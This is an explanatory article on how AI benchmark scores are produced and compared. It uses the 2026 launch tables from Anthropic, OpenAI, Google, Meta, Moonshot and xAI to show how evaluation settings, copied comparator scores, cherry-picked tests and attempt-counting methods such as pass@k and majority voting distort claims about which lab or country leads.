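# How policymakers and the public misread capability comparisons between AI labs

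## What a benchmark score measures and how it reaches the public

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China run their models on benchmarks and publish the results, usually as percentages. Independent testers also run the models and publish results. Customers use the results to choose products, investors use them to judge companies, and officials cite them when arguing about which country leads in AI.

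A benchmark is only partly like a school exam. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* notes that AI exams, unlike the American SAT, usually have no proctor and reuse the same questions year after year. More importantly for comparing companies, each developer decides how to word the questions for its own model, how long the model may work, and which tools it may use. Two percentages printed side by side can therefore come from rather different exams.

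### From a question to a score

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divides an evaluation into a dataset of questions with target answers, a "solver" that obtains an answer from the model, and a scorer that marks it. Everyone who runs a given benchmark starts from roughly the same dataset, but the solver and scorer vary a good deal.

In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert quotes a question from a test called MMLU: what was GDP per capita in the United States in 1850, in 2011 prices? The options are about $300, $3,000, $8,000 and $15,000.

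The tester first puts the question into a prompt, the text that the model receives. Early prompts showed the model several solved examples. A later one that Lambert reproduces asks for concise reasoning and a fixed closing phrase containing the chosen letter. The tester also sets the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, and other settings that limit the answer's length or how much the model may reason before answering. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, compared how four software libraries give a model the same multiple-choice test. It found that no two used the same prompt template and that their default temperatures were 0, 0.5 or 1.

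The model then writes its answer, perhaps several paragraphs ending in a letter, and a program searches the text for that letter. If the program looks for "Answer: B" and the model writes that the second option is correct, the model gets no credit even when B is the right answer. Random guessing on a four-option test scores 25% on average, but three older models scored 13% to 15% in Epoch AI's tests because they did not put their answers in the required form.

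Graders check multiple-choice answers against a key and run tests on the code a model writes for programming tasks. For open questions, a second AI model often judges the answers, so the choice of judge also affects the score.

The last step is averaging. Models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so careful testers repeat the test. For example, under the rules in Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the company asks the model each of 198 questions five times and divides the number of correct answers by 990, so a model with 891 correct answers scores 90%. This score is called pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. Other ways of counting attempts can give the same model a higher score.

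Evaluation settings are everything that affects a score apart from the model and the tasks: the prompt, sampling, tools, computing budget, grading and harness. A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. It matters most when the model works as an agent, taking many steps on a computer. Epoch AI reports that switching only the harness changed results on one programming benchmark by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

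Settings do not always matter this much. When Epoch AI varied prompt and temperature for one OpenAI model on the 198-question test, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain on such a short test. It also found that developers' own scores on that test generally match independent runs, with some exceptions. Anthropic reported 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the difference to settings but could not tell which ones, because testers often do not publish their prompt and temperature. Tools can have a larger effect. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 74% to 38% on a materials-science benchmark when researchers took away its tools.

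The rule for scoring refusals can matter as much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has safeguards that refuse some scientific questions, and an optional "fallback" passes those questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI recorded 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback on, which ranked second. Counting the refusals as failures gave 55.56%, which ranked 94th. Both figures are correct, but the first measures a product that combines two models, and the second measures what Fable 5 will answer alone.

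A score thus belongs to a model under particular settings, and good testers report those settings with it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists temperatures, answer limits, graders and the number of retries after a failed connection (up to 30). The firm's page for Anthropic's newest model, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, labels its first-place index score of 65 "Max, Default Fallback", meaning maximum reasoning effort with the fallback on. Each task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes.

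### Six tests that come up often

- MMLU, from 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to law. It mostly measures knowledge, and leading models have long been near its ceiling.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option science questions, written so that a non-expert with a search engine would still fail them. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, count 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. One question is worth about half a percentage point.
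- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest for strong secondary-school students. Testers use each year's problems as a separate benchmark.
- SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix 500 real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it. It was a standard item in model launches until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had met the material in training.
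- FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI runs it and keeps nearly all of the problems private.
- The Arena has no answer key. Visitors to a website compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. It keeps separate rankings for different uses, such as general text and front-end coding (the visible part of websites).

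### The launch table

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a launch table, which lists the new model's benchmark scores beside those of its rivals. Moonshot AI's launch post *Kimi K3* (July 2026) has a typical one, with 35 rows and six models. The table is difficult to read because, according to its footnotes, a model ran in one of three harnesses depending on the row, and many of the rivals' scores came from their developers' announcements, official leaderboards or independent testers.

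Such figures can also change after publication. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, the launch post listed Kimi K3 at 88.3 and Fable 5 at 84.6. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, the technical summary that accompanies the downloadable model, lists K3 at the same 88.3 but Fable 5 at 88.0, which reduces K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3.

Developers publish these tables partly because buyers want numbers on the day of release and thorough independent testing takes time. The tables are also advertising. Baack and colleagues argue that press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where the field learns which model is best, and that developers choose benchmarks partly to position themselves in the market. In 139 releases by 11 developers in 2025, they found 231 different benchmarks, 63.2% of which appeared in only one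 developer's announcements. Readers can't compare scores on those benchmarks with scores from another developer's announcement.

None of this means a lab is being dishonest when it publishes a launch table. Moonshot, for example, wrote in its own post that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From the footnote to the policy argument

The fullest account of a score usually sits in a footnote, either in the launch post or in the system card, a long document on a model's testing and safety. Few people read that far. An invented example shows what can disappear as the number moves on:

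| Stage | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| System card footnote | A: 72.0%, mean of five runs, own harness, maximum effort. B: 70.5%, from its developer's website, different harness | Nothing yet |
| Launch chart | A 72.0, B 70.5 | Runs, harnesses, effort, the origin of B's score |
| Headline | A beats B at coding | The name of the test and the size of the gap |
| Official's post | A's country has taken the lead in AI | The fact that the evidence concerns two products and one kind of task |
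| Policy argument | Export controls have failed | The score itself |

A benchmark score can become misleading on its way to the public without anyone lying, because each person shortens what the last one wrote, and speed makes this worse. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported record scores less than an hour after the announcement, too soon for a reporter to rerun any of the tests. The article opens by presenting two new frontier models, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Specialist writers can be just as brief. Latent Space's *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1* remarked that "the benchmark table speaks for itself" about an earlier release in the series.

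Labs sometimes publish a caveat to a score only after the press has covered the model. In its launch post of 16 July, Moonshot reported that K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs. The model card, which cites scores as of 23 July, adds that Fable 5 switched to its fallback on 35% of the tasks and that this may have lowered its result. By then the coverage was a week old, and Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) had already relayed analysts' view that the model showed the limits of US chip controls. On 26 July, Fortune (2026) still wrote that an Arena benchmark ranked K3 as "the best model currently available", though K3's first place was in front-end coding.

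It is debatable how common this is. Baack and colleagues cite one analysis that found news coverage often takes the industry's claims at face value. They also cite an analysis of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, which found that reporting did not necessarily add to the hype.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Much of the confusion comes from treating different claims as one. In *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Ji and Pedone move from the top of a front-end coding leaderboard to the capability gap between the United States and China in a single sentence. The gap may have been closing, but a coding leaderboard is weak evidence of that.

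The narrowest claim is that model A scored higher than model B on a given test. To support it, a reader needs both models' scores on the same tasks, under comparable settings, and a gap larger than chance variation between runs would produce. A good table of scores published at a model's launch can provide this for each test it lists.

The claim that one model is more capable than another is about work outside the test. Supporting it takes several tests that agree, settings that bring out each model's best, and some reason to think that the tests track the ability in question. Benchmark designers often don't establish the last point. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found that 160 of 454 compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar abilities. Tests also disagree. In November 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first, while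 Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206 professional tasks and called it bad at software engineering. A top ranking also doesn't show that a model can do a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave tasks from Epoch AI's own work to six models, including the two that lead its capability index, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

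A comparison of two products provides only part of the evidence needed to show that a developer or a country is ahead. Companies have models they have not released, and release dates are staggered, so whoever launched last tends to look strongest. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) mentions, well below the headline, that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building newer systems. To establish a lead, a comparison would have to cover the best models on each side over a period rather than on one launch day, and specify whether the lead is in ability, price or time. A comparison between countries would also have to cover all the main developers in each.

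### The checks, in order

The checks below start with a single score and end with the claim that one lab leads. This order saves effort, because a statistical test on two scores is of little use if only one of the models had tools.

1. Where did each number come from, and why did the developer choose that test?
2. How many attempts lie behind each score?
3. Did the models get equivalent prompts, and did the grader accept their answer formats?
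4. Did they have the same tools and agent software, and face the same subset of tasks?
5. Is the model in the table the one that people can use?
6. Is the gap larger than chance would produce?
7. Does the gap justify a lead stated in percent or in months?

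## Finding out where each number came from and why it was chosen

The new model's scores in a launch table almost always come from its developer. As with Kimi K3, the scores for rival models, known as comparator scores, may be the developer's own measurements or copied from someone else. It is worth checking where each score came from before comparing any of them.

The first week of September 2026 is a good practice case because Meta's launch fell in the same week as major announcements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). All four companies released models and published their scores on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch so that they would not be in models' training data. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%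 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%.

Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that nobody ran the four models in one controlled experiment, although these numbers look like a ranking, with Meta first and Anthropic eight points behind.

### Four scores from four companies

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports the average of five DeepSWE runs at maximum reasoning effort. It adds that the benchmark's hidden tests often fit only one reference solution, so they failed some of the model's valid answers. This may well be true, but other models faced the same tests and could have lost points in the same way.

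Meta ran Muse Spark at its "max" setting with a small agent program called mini-swe-agent. According to Tenten, a site that examined Meta's methodology page, Meta took its rivals' scores from the official leaderboard, which the company Datacurve maintains. Marie reports that Google took its rivals' scores from the same leaderboard. According to a note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the table there gives each model's maximum score "at any effort", meaning the best result among the effort settings.

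| New model | Its DeepSWE score | Disclosed conditions | Score for Claude Opus 5 in the same company's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Anthropic's run, maximum effort, mean of five trials | No DeepSWE row |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | Google's launch table; rivals from Datacurve | 74.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Meta's run, "max" setting, mini-swe-agent; rivals from Datacurve | 74.0% |
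| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI's table, best result at any effort | 73.7% |

Google's table puts Opus 5 ahead of Gemini, 74.0 to 73.7, while OpenAI's puts Gemini ahead, 73.8 to 73.7. Rounding probably explains the different order, since Datacurve's board listed both models at 74% on 4 September. Each of the 113 tasks is worth 0.9 points, so Muse Spark's lead over Gemini is about two tasks.

Fable 5.1's lower score is harder to explain. In OpenAI's table, two older Claude models score higher, Fable 5 at 69.9% and Opus 5 at 73.7%. Fable 5.1 may be worse at these tasks, but some of the drop could come from a difference in set-up, because its 67.4% comes from Anthropic's own run, while the figure for Opus 5 matches Datacurve's board.

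### Copied scores and conflicting ones

Scores that match to the decimal are a good sign that one company copied another's numbers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, OpenAI's table lists three Claude models at 65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6% with tools. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* has the same three figures. Results vary from run to run, so OpenAI would be unlikely to get all three by running the test itself.

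Copying a score from another source is often harmless. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured Opus 5 at 52.3%, and the public leaderboard had it at 51.8%. Google used the leaderboard figure, according to Vellum, and OpenAI's page lists 52.6%. These scores differ by less than the standard error Anthropic gives for its own score, which is 1.6 to 2 percentage points.

The labs' tables give different scores for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, in which an agent works through long tasks on a virtual computer and gets partial credit for the steps it completes. Opus 5 scores 75.4% in Anthropic's table, 70.2% in OpenAI's and 68.3% in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. Anthropic had re-run the benchmark on task files that its creators released in August, with further fixes to the set-up and grading. In its launch post, Anthropic left the rivals' cells in that row blank and explained that the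 new scores weren't comparable with earlier ones. Marie reports that Google copied the 75.4% from that post anyway, and Tabbit's copy of Google's table shows it beside 59.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Instead of Anthropic's version, OpenAI used a subset of tasks that work offline, on which the benchmark's creators had tested the Claude models.

Gemini trails Opus 5 by a wide margin whichever figure one uses. For the other two launches the choice matters:

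- Muse Spark scored 66.9%, which is 1.4 points behind Meta's figure for Opus 5 and 8.5 points behind Anthropic's.
- Astra scored 72.6%, which is 2.4 points ahead of OpenAI's figure for Opus 5 and 2.8 points behind Anthropic's.

The comparison to trust is the one in which both models faced the same tasks. For Astra, that is the 2.4-point lead.

The discrepancy is even larger on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete a workflow in a simulated company. Opus 5 scores 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Anthropic's figure comes from a leaderboard that uses private tasks. Meta may have used public ones, which would explain much of the difference.

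Astra's 41.4% from OpenAI and Muse Spark's 49.6% from Meta aren't directly comparable, though a reader who put them side by side would conclude that Meta was eight points ahead. A quick way to catch this mistake is to look for a model that appears in both companies' tables. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 18.1% in OpenAI's table and 46.7% in Meta's, so the companies can't have run the same test in the same way. Astra beats Sol by 23.3 points in OpenAI's table, while Muse Spark beats it by 2.9 in Meta's. Points from two different versions of a test aren't interchangeable, but these margins suggest that Astra is the stronger model on such work.

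A company's own documents can also give different scores for the same model. Google's launch table listed Gemini 3.8 Flash at 89.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and its predecessor at 85.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists them at 90.8% and 81.6%, a gain of 9.2 points.

### Fresh runs against old numbers

Marie mainly objects to comparing models tested under unequal conditions. A developer may spend days finding good settings for its new model and run it with the newest agent software at the highest effort setting. The rival model's score may be a year old, or come from a third party that used a lower effort setting.

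Many launches come with methodology pages, which often show where each number came from and why it was chosen. For Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google DeepMind took other companies' scores from their own reports unless it noted otherwise. It used results at a rival's maximum reasoning setting when they were available, and the best available result when they were not. In May 2026, Google averaged its own models' scores on one coding test over five runs with an internal version of its agent software (Google, 2026). According to Tenten, Meta warned in September that its settings for other companies' models were a best effort and not necessarily the ones their developers would choose.

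One example is the ARC-AGI-3 row in OpenAI's table, which lists Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on a test of abstract reasoning in unfamiliar environments. A footnote discloses that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which changed two settings. The Next Web (2026) reported the jump as 7.8% to 99.9%. In kibae's discussion thread *GPT-6 Astra*, a reader called intenex quoted an estimate from the test's scorecard that Sol would reach about 30% with that harness. If the estimate is right, the new model still accounts for most of the gain, about 70 of the 92 points, and the harness accounts for the other 22.

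Small advantages in how a model is tested matter more when scores are close. The coding benchmark FrontierCode fails a solution for changes outside the task, and OpenAI gave Astra an additional instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced such changes by Fable 5.1, but reported the model's scores without it. Astra scored 64.5% on the larger version of the test and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%, a gap that the instruction alone might explain.

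Marie defends reusing a rival's published scores instead of rerunning its model, when the publisher names the source and the test conditions are the same. A developer knows how to get the best out of its own model, and a competitor may not. Reuse also saves money on tests that can take an agent many hours.

Reruns can also lower a rival's score. On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations written by physicians, Anthropic measured Fable 5.1 at 62.1% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. OpenAI retested it with GPT-5.4 as the grader and got 58.1%. OpenAI followed the benchmark's intended procedure, disclosed the change, and used the same grader throughout its table. Even so, the ranking depends on who tested Fable 5.1, because OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5%, which is above OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 but below Anthropic's.

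### Whether developers inflate their own scores

Epoch AI checked self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond against its own runs. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025. For each one it calculated a z-score, the number of standard errors between the two results:

z = (developer's score − Epoch AI's score) ÷ Epoch AI's standard error

OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI got 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points. The 1.2-point gap is 0.55 standard errors, which is its z-score. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 59% of the time. Epoch AI counted a difference as significant only if that probability was below 5%, which requires a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. None of the eight differences was significant, with z-scores ranging from −1.0 for Mistral Large, whose reported score came from a third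 party that Mistral had endorsed, to 1.0 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

This is good evidence against large, routine inflation on GPQA, but much weaker evidence against inflation of a few points. OpenAI would have had to report almost 89% for GPT-5 before the test flagged the score, because 1.96 standard errors is 4.3 points. For models with a standard error of 3.2 points, the threshold is 6.3 points, which is larger than many of the gaps in launch tables.

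Six of the eight reported scores were above Epoch AI's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Chance alone would put six or more of the eight above about one time in seven, so this is at most weak evidence of a small upward bias. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a user on Google's developer forum found that Gemini models scored 3 to 4 points below Google's published figures, a gap that Epoch AI's method could easily miss.

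Epoch AI also notes that its study covers only one model per developer and one benchmark, and that any bias in its own method would distort the comparison. Taking only each developer's best model left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose published score was ten points above Epoch AI's result. GPQA is fairly easy to reproduce because its questions are multiple-choice. The agent tests that fill launch tables in 2026 involve many more settings, so agreement on GPQA is a poor guide to agreement on them.

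### Choosing the tests

A table can mislead even if every score in it is accurate, because the publisher decides which rows to include. Suppose models A and B are equally good overall and someone runs both on 35 tests, the number of rows in Moonshot AI's table for Kimi K3. Each test suits one model a little better than the other. The gaps between their scores follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two thirds are smaller than 3 points. Each company then publishes the ten tests that most favour its own model.

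| Tests in the table | Typical number of wins for A | Average lead for A |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 17 or 18 | 0 points |
| The ten best for A | 10 | 3.5 points |
| The ten best for B | 0 | −3.5 points |

On average, the highest ten of 35 draws from a bell curve lie about 1.16 standard deviations above the centre, and 1.16 × 3 gives the figure of roughly 3.5. A will have at least ten wins to choose from 99.7% of the time. Each company can therefore publish accurate results that show it winning every row. Running each test more carefully won't help, because the lead comes from the choice of rows.

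Developers can leave out a test for reasons other than a poor score. They favour tests that matter to their customers, and old tests stop being informative once every model does well on them. Still, Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5.1 had seven tests, and the new model beat Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wherever the table listed a score for them. The system card has a longer summary table, in which Fable 5.1 trails another model on five tests. For example, it scored 54.7% on SWE-bench Multimodal, a coding test that includes images, while Opus 5 scored 59.4%. The launch post left out all five of those tests, as well as DeepSWE, which the card covers in a separate passage, but it also left out two tests that Fable 5.1 led.

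OpenAI's table includes some tests on which Astra lost. Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, against 65.0% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI calls Astra the world's most intelligent model, but Astra is fourth of six in the same table on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The table leaves out GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, even though Artificial Analysis built it from OpenAI's tasks. Fable 5.1 led on that test in Anthropic's table. Astra's score is worth looking up elsewhere, though a missing row doesn't prove that a model did badly.

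Blank cells in a comparison table can have good explanations. OpenAI left Fable out of three life-science tests because Fable refuses most of the questions. Rows marked "internal" deserve more caution, since outsiders cannot rerun those tests. OpenAI's table has several such rows, and Meta's has one.

### Choosing the rivals and drawing the chart

The publisher also chooses which models to compare its own with. Fortune (2026) reported that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, it said the model beat older OpenAI and Anthropic models but did not compare it with their latest releases. Muse Spark ranked behind those newer models on one coding leaderboard.

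Meta's September table is a less obvious case. It includes Opus 5 but not Fable 5, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. The omission is less convenient for Meta than it looks, because Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5 on several of Meta's tests. In Anthropic's table, for example, Opus 5 scored 1824 on GDPval-AA and Fable 5 scored 1723. Fable 5.1 had come out only the day before Meta's table.

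An old score can make a current rival look weaker than it is. In March 2024, Anthropic launched Claude 3 with a table that used the scores OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. On MMLU, Claude 3 Opus led 86.8% to 86.4%. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for that model with better prompts. Readers who skipped the footnote would have thought Claude had beaten the latest version of GPT-4.

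A chart can also distort the numbers it shows. During the GPT-5 launch broadcast in August 2025, OpenAI showed a bar chart of SWE-bench Verified scores with equally tall bars for 69.1% and 30.8%. The bar for 52.8%, GPT-5's score without extended reasoning, was taller than both. Anyone who read the printed numbers could spot the error. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the mistake, and the chart in the written announcement was correct.

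A shortened axis is more common and harder to notice. With scores of 72.0% and 70.5%, the first bar is 2% taller than the second if the axis starts at zero, but four times as tall if it starts at 70. Anthropic used shortened axes for a set of charts on model welfare in the Fable 5.1 system card, and the caption warned that differences between the bars were "visually magnified". People who post screenshots of charts usually leave out the caption, so it is safer to read the numbers and ignore the bars.

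### A table with more losses than wins

Some labs publish launch tables in which rival models do better than their own. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026 with a table of ten tests that showed the best score in each row in bold. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* counts three wins for Grok, five for Claude Fable 5 and two for GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE, Grok scored 65.9% and Sol 73%.

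xAI's rule for comparator scores was also generous. It used the best result that it could find for each rival, whether from the developer or another public source. Grok ran at "high" effort and the two rivals at "max", so the settings weren't equal, but the difference probably didn't help Grok. Onyx Digital Intelligence did not trace each rival's score to its source, so some copying errors could remain.

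The claims that followed were less candid than the table. Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, called Grok 4.6 "objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost". Grok was cheaper, but a combined ranking depends on how the factors are weighted, and Musk gave no weights. Within a day, a widely viewed post on X said that Grok had crushed GPT-5.6 Sol, and included a screenshot of results from GDPval-AA, one of the three tests Grok won. Grok's rating on that test was 1753 and Sol's was 1728. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a 25-point lead means that graders would prefer Grok's work about 54% of the time.

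## Checking how many attempts lie behind each score

*System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) reports that when OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o were given a mathematics exam again with the same prompts, they sometimes got questions wrong that they had answered correctly before. Because answers vary, a tester has to decide how many to collect for each question and how to turn them into a score.

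The number of attempts behind a score can change it a good deal. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* gives three scores for the company's o1 model on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest. With one answer per problem, o1 averaged 74%. It scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a program trained to rate answers chose among 1,000. OpenAI based its remark that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the United States on the 93% score, although each student hands in only one set of answers.

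### Six ways to count attempts

| Measure | What earns credit for a task | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | The model's only answer is right | How often is the first answer right? |
| Average over several runs (avg@k) | As for pass@1, but the tester repeats the whole test k times and averages the scores | The same, with less noise |
| pass@k | At least one of k answers is right | Can the model solve the task at all in k tries? |
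| Majority vote (cons@k) | The most frequent of k answers is right | How good is the answer that the model gives most often? |
| Best-of-n with a selector | The answer that a selector picks from n is right | How good are the model and the selector together? |
| pass^k | All k answers are right | Can a user rely on the model every time? |

Pass@1 is closest to ordinary use, because most people ask a question once and work with the answer they get. An average over several runs estimates the same quantity, so it is fair to compare a five-run average with a single run, though the single run is less precise. Lambert says scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, went from noisy to very stable once testers averaged ten runs. Developers haven't agreed on how many runs to average, and the number used for SWE-bench Verified has changed from one release to the next.

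Pass@k and best-of-n sound alike, but in pass@k the tester looks for a right answer among the attempts using an answer key, which a user doesn't have. In best-of-n, a selector has to choose one attempt without the key and will sometimes pick a wrong answer when a right one was available.

Some users do have something close to an answer key. A programmer can run tests on each attempt, and a computer can check a formal proof. Someone trying to break into a computer system also finds out quickly which attempt worked, so pass@k may be more informative than pass@1 for an official worried about that kind of misuse.

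The best settings for one measure may be poor for another. Lambert notes that a higher temperature can lower pass@1 but raise pass@100. The answers become more varied, so more of them are bad, but at least one of a hundred is more likely to be right.

### Two models with the same single-attempt score

Suppose model A always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Model B solves each task half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but they differ sharply on the measures that use more attempts.

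| Attempts (k) | A's pass@k | B's pass@k | A's pass^k | B's pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 93.8% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 50% | 99.6% | 50% | 0.4% |

More attempts don't change A's score. B's chance of failing a task eight times in a row is 0.5 to the eighth power, or about 0.4%, so it has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once. Its chance of succeeding all eight times is also about 0.4%.

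B is better for someone who can easily check answers and throw away the bad ones. Someone who can't is better off with A, because they can learn from experience which tasks to give it. Real models fall somewhere between the two, and pass@1 alone doesn't show where.

A table that mixes pass@1 and pass@8 scores can show a lead where there is no difference in capability. B's pass@8 is almost 50 points higher than its own pass@1.

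### Estimating pass@k

Testers can measure pass@k by collecting exactly k answers per task and checking whether any is right, but *PythonSaga* (2024) points out that the result varies a lot from one test to the next. They usually prefer a formula from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex. The formula uses a larger number of answers, n, of which c are right.

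Imagine drawing k of the n answers at random, without putting any back. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Since n − c answers are wrong, C(n − c, k) of the draws contain only wrong answers. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that a draw contains no right answer, and subtracting that from 1 gives the estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

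The benchmark score is the average of this figure over all the tasks. If a task has fewer than k wrong answers, every draw of k answers must include a right one, so the estimate for that task is 100%.

For example, suppose a model answers a task ten times and gets it right three times, and the tester wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five answers from ten, and 21 ways to choose five from the seven wrong ones. The chance of drawing only wrong answers is 21 ÷ 252, or 8.3%, so the estimate is 91.7%.

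A naive alternative is to treat the observed 30% success rate as exact. The chance of five failures in a row is then 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, so pass@5 is 83.2%, which is 8.5 points lower for the same ten answers.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that the naive formula consistently gives too low a figure. The naive figure here matches the true pass@5 of a model that succeeds 30% of the time, which is 83.2%, but the tester doesn't know the true rate and has only ten answers to estimate it from. If such a model produced many batches of ten, the naive estimates would average only 76.0%. An unlucky batch lowers the estimate a lot, while a lucky one can't raise it much because it is already near 100%.

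The formula based on draws has no such bias. If the true success rate is p, any particular set of k answers has a (1 − p)^k chance of being all wrong. The formula calculates the share of possible sets that are all wrong, so that share also averages (1 − p)^k, even though the sets overlap. Over many batches from the 30% model, the estimate averages the true value, 83.2%.

Similar counting gives the estimate for pass^k, which is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), the share of draws that contain only right answers. A model that gets a task right five times out of six has an estimated pass^4 of 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

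When k is 1, the pass@k formula reduces to c ÷ n, the success rate, so a pass@1 score can rest on any number of answers. *PythonSaga* notes that the developers of the programming model StarCoder used 200 answers per task for open models and 20 for models they accessed over the internet. The smaller number makes the second group's scores less precise, but it doesn't favour either group.

### When a majority vote helps

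A majority vote needs no answer key, so users could run one themselves by asking the model the same question many times. It helps when the model's most common answer is the right one.

If a model picks the right answer 60% of the time on a question with two plausible answers, a majority vote over 8 attempts gets it right 71% of the time and a vote over 64 about 95% of the time, with ties settled at random. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the same votes get it right 29% and 5% of the time. A vote over 64 attempts can therefore almost always get a question wrong even though the model often gets it right in a single attempt.

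The right answer wins the vote if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if it gets less than half. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over seven wrong answers, a vote over 64 attempts will pick the right one well over 90% of the time. Voting therefore suits contests like AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and mistakes can be spread over many different answers. On a four-option test, all the mistakes are split among three options, so a tempting wrong one can win more easily.

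Adding more votes brings smaller and smaller gains. The score approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, and it can't go higher.

Even one company's voted scores may not be comparable over time. OpenAI used votes among 64 attempts for o1, but *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports votes among 8. In the 60% example, that change would lower the score by 24 points. Voting made little difference for o4-mini, which scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 with one attempt and 100% with a vote among 8. The model could also run Python code in these tests, and OpenAI warned readers not to compare the results with scores from models without tools.

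### The Grok 3 dispute

In February 2025, two AI companies argued publicly over majority voting. xAI had just released early versions of Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini, both with a reasoning mode. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a contest held just a week earlier. A chart showed both Grok models scoring above o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini model at its high reasoning setting.

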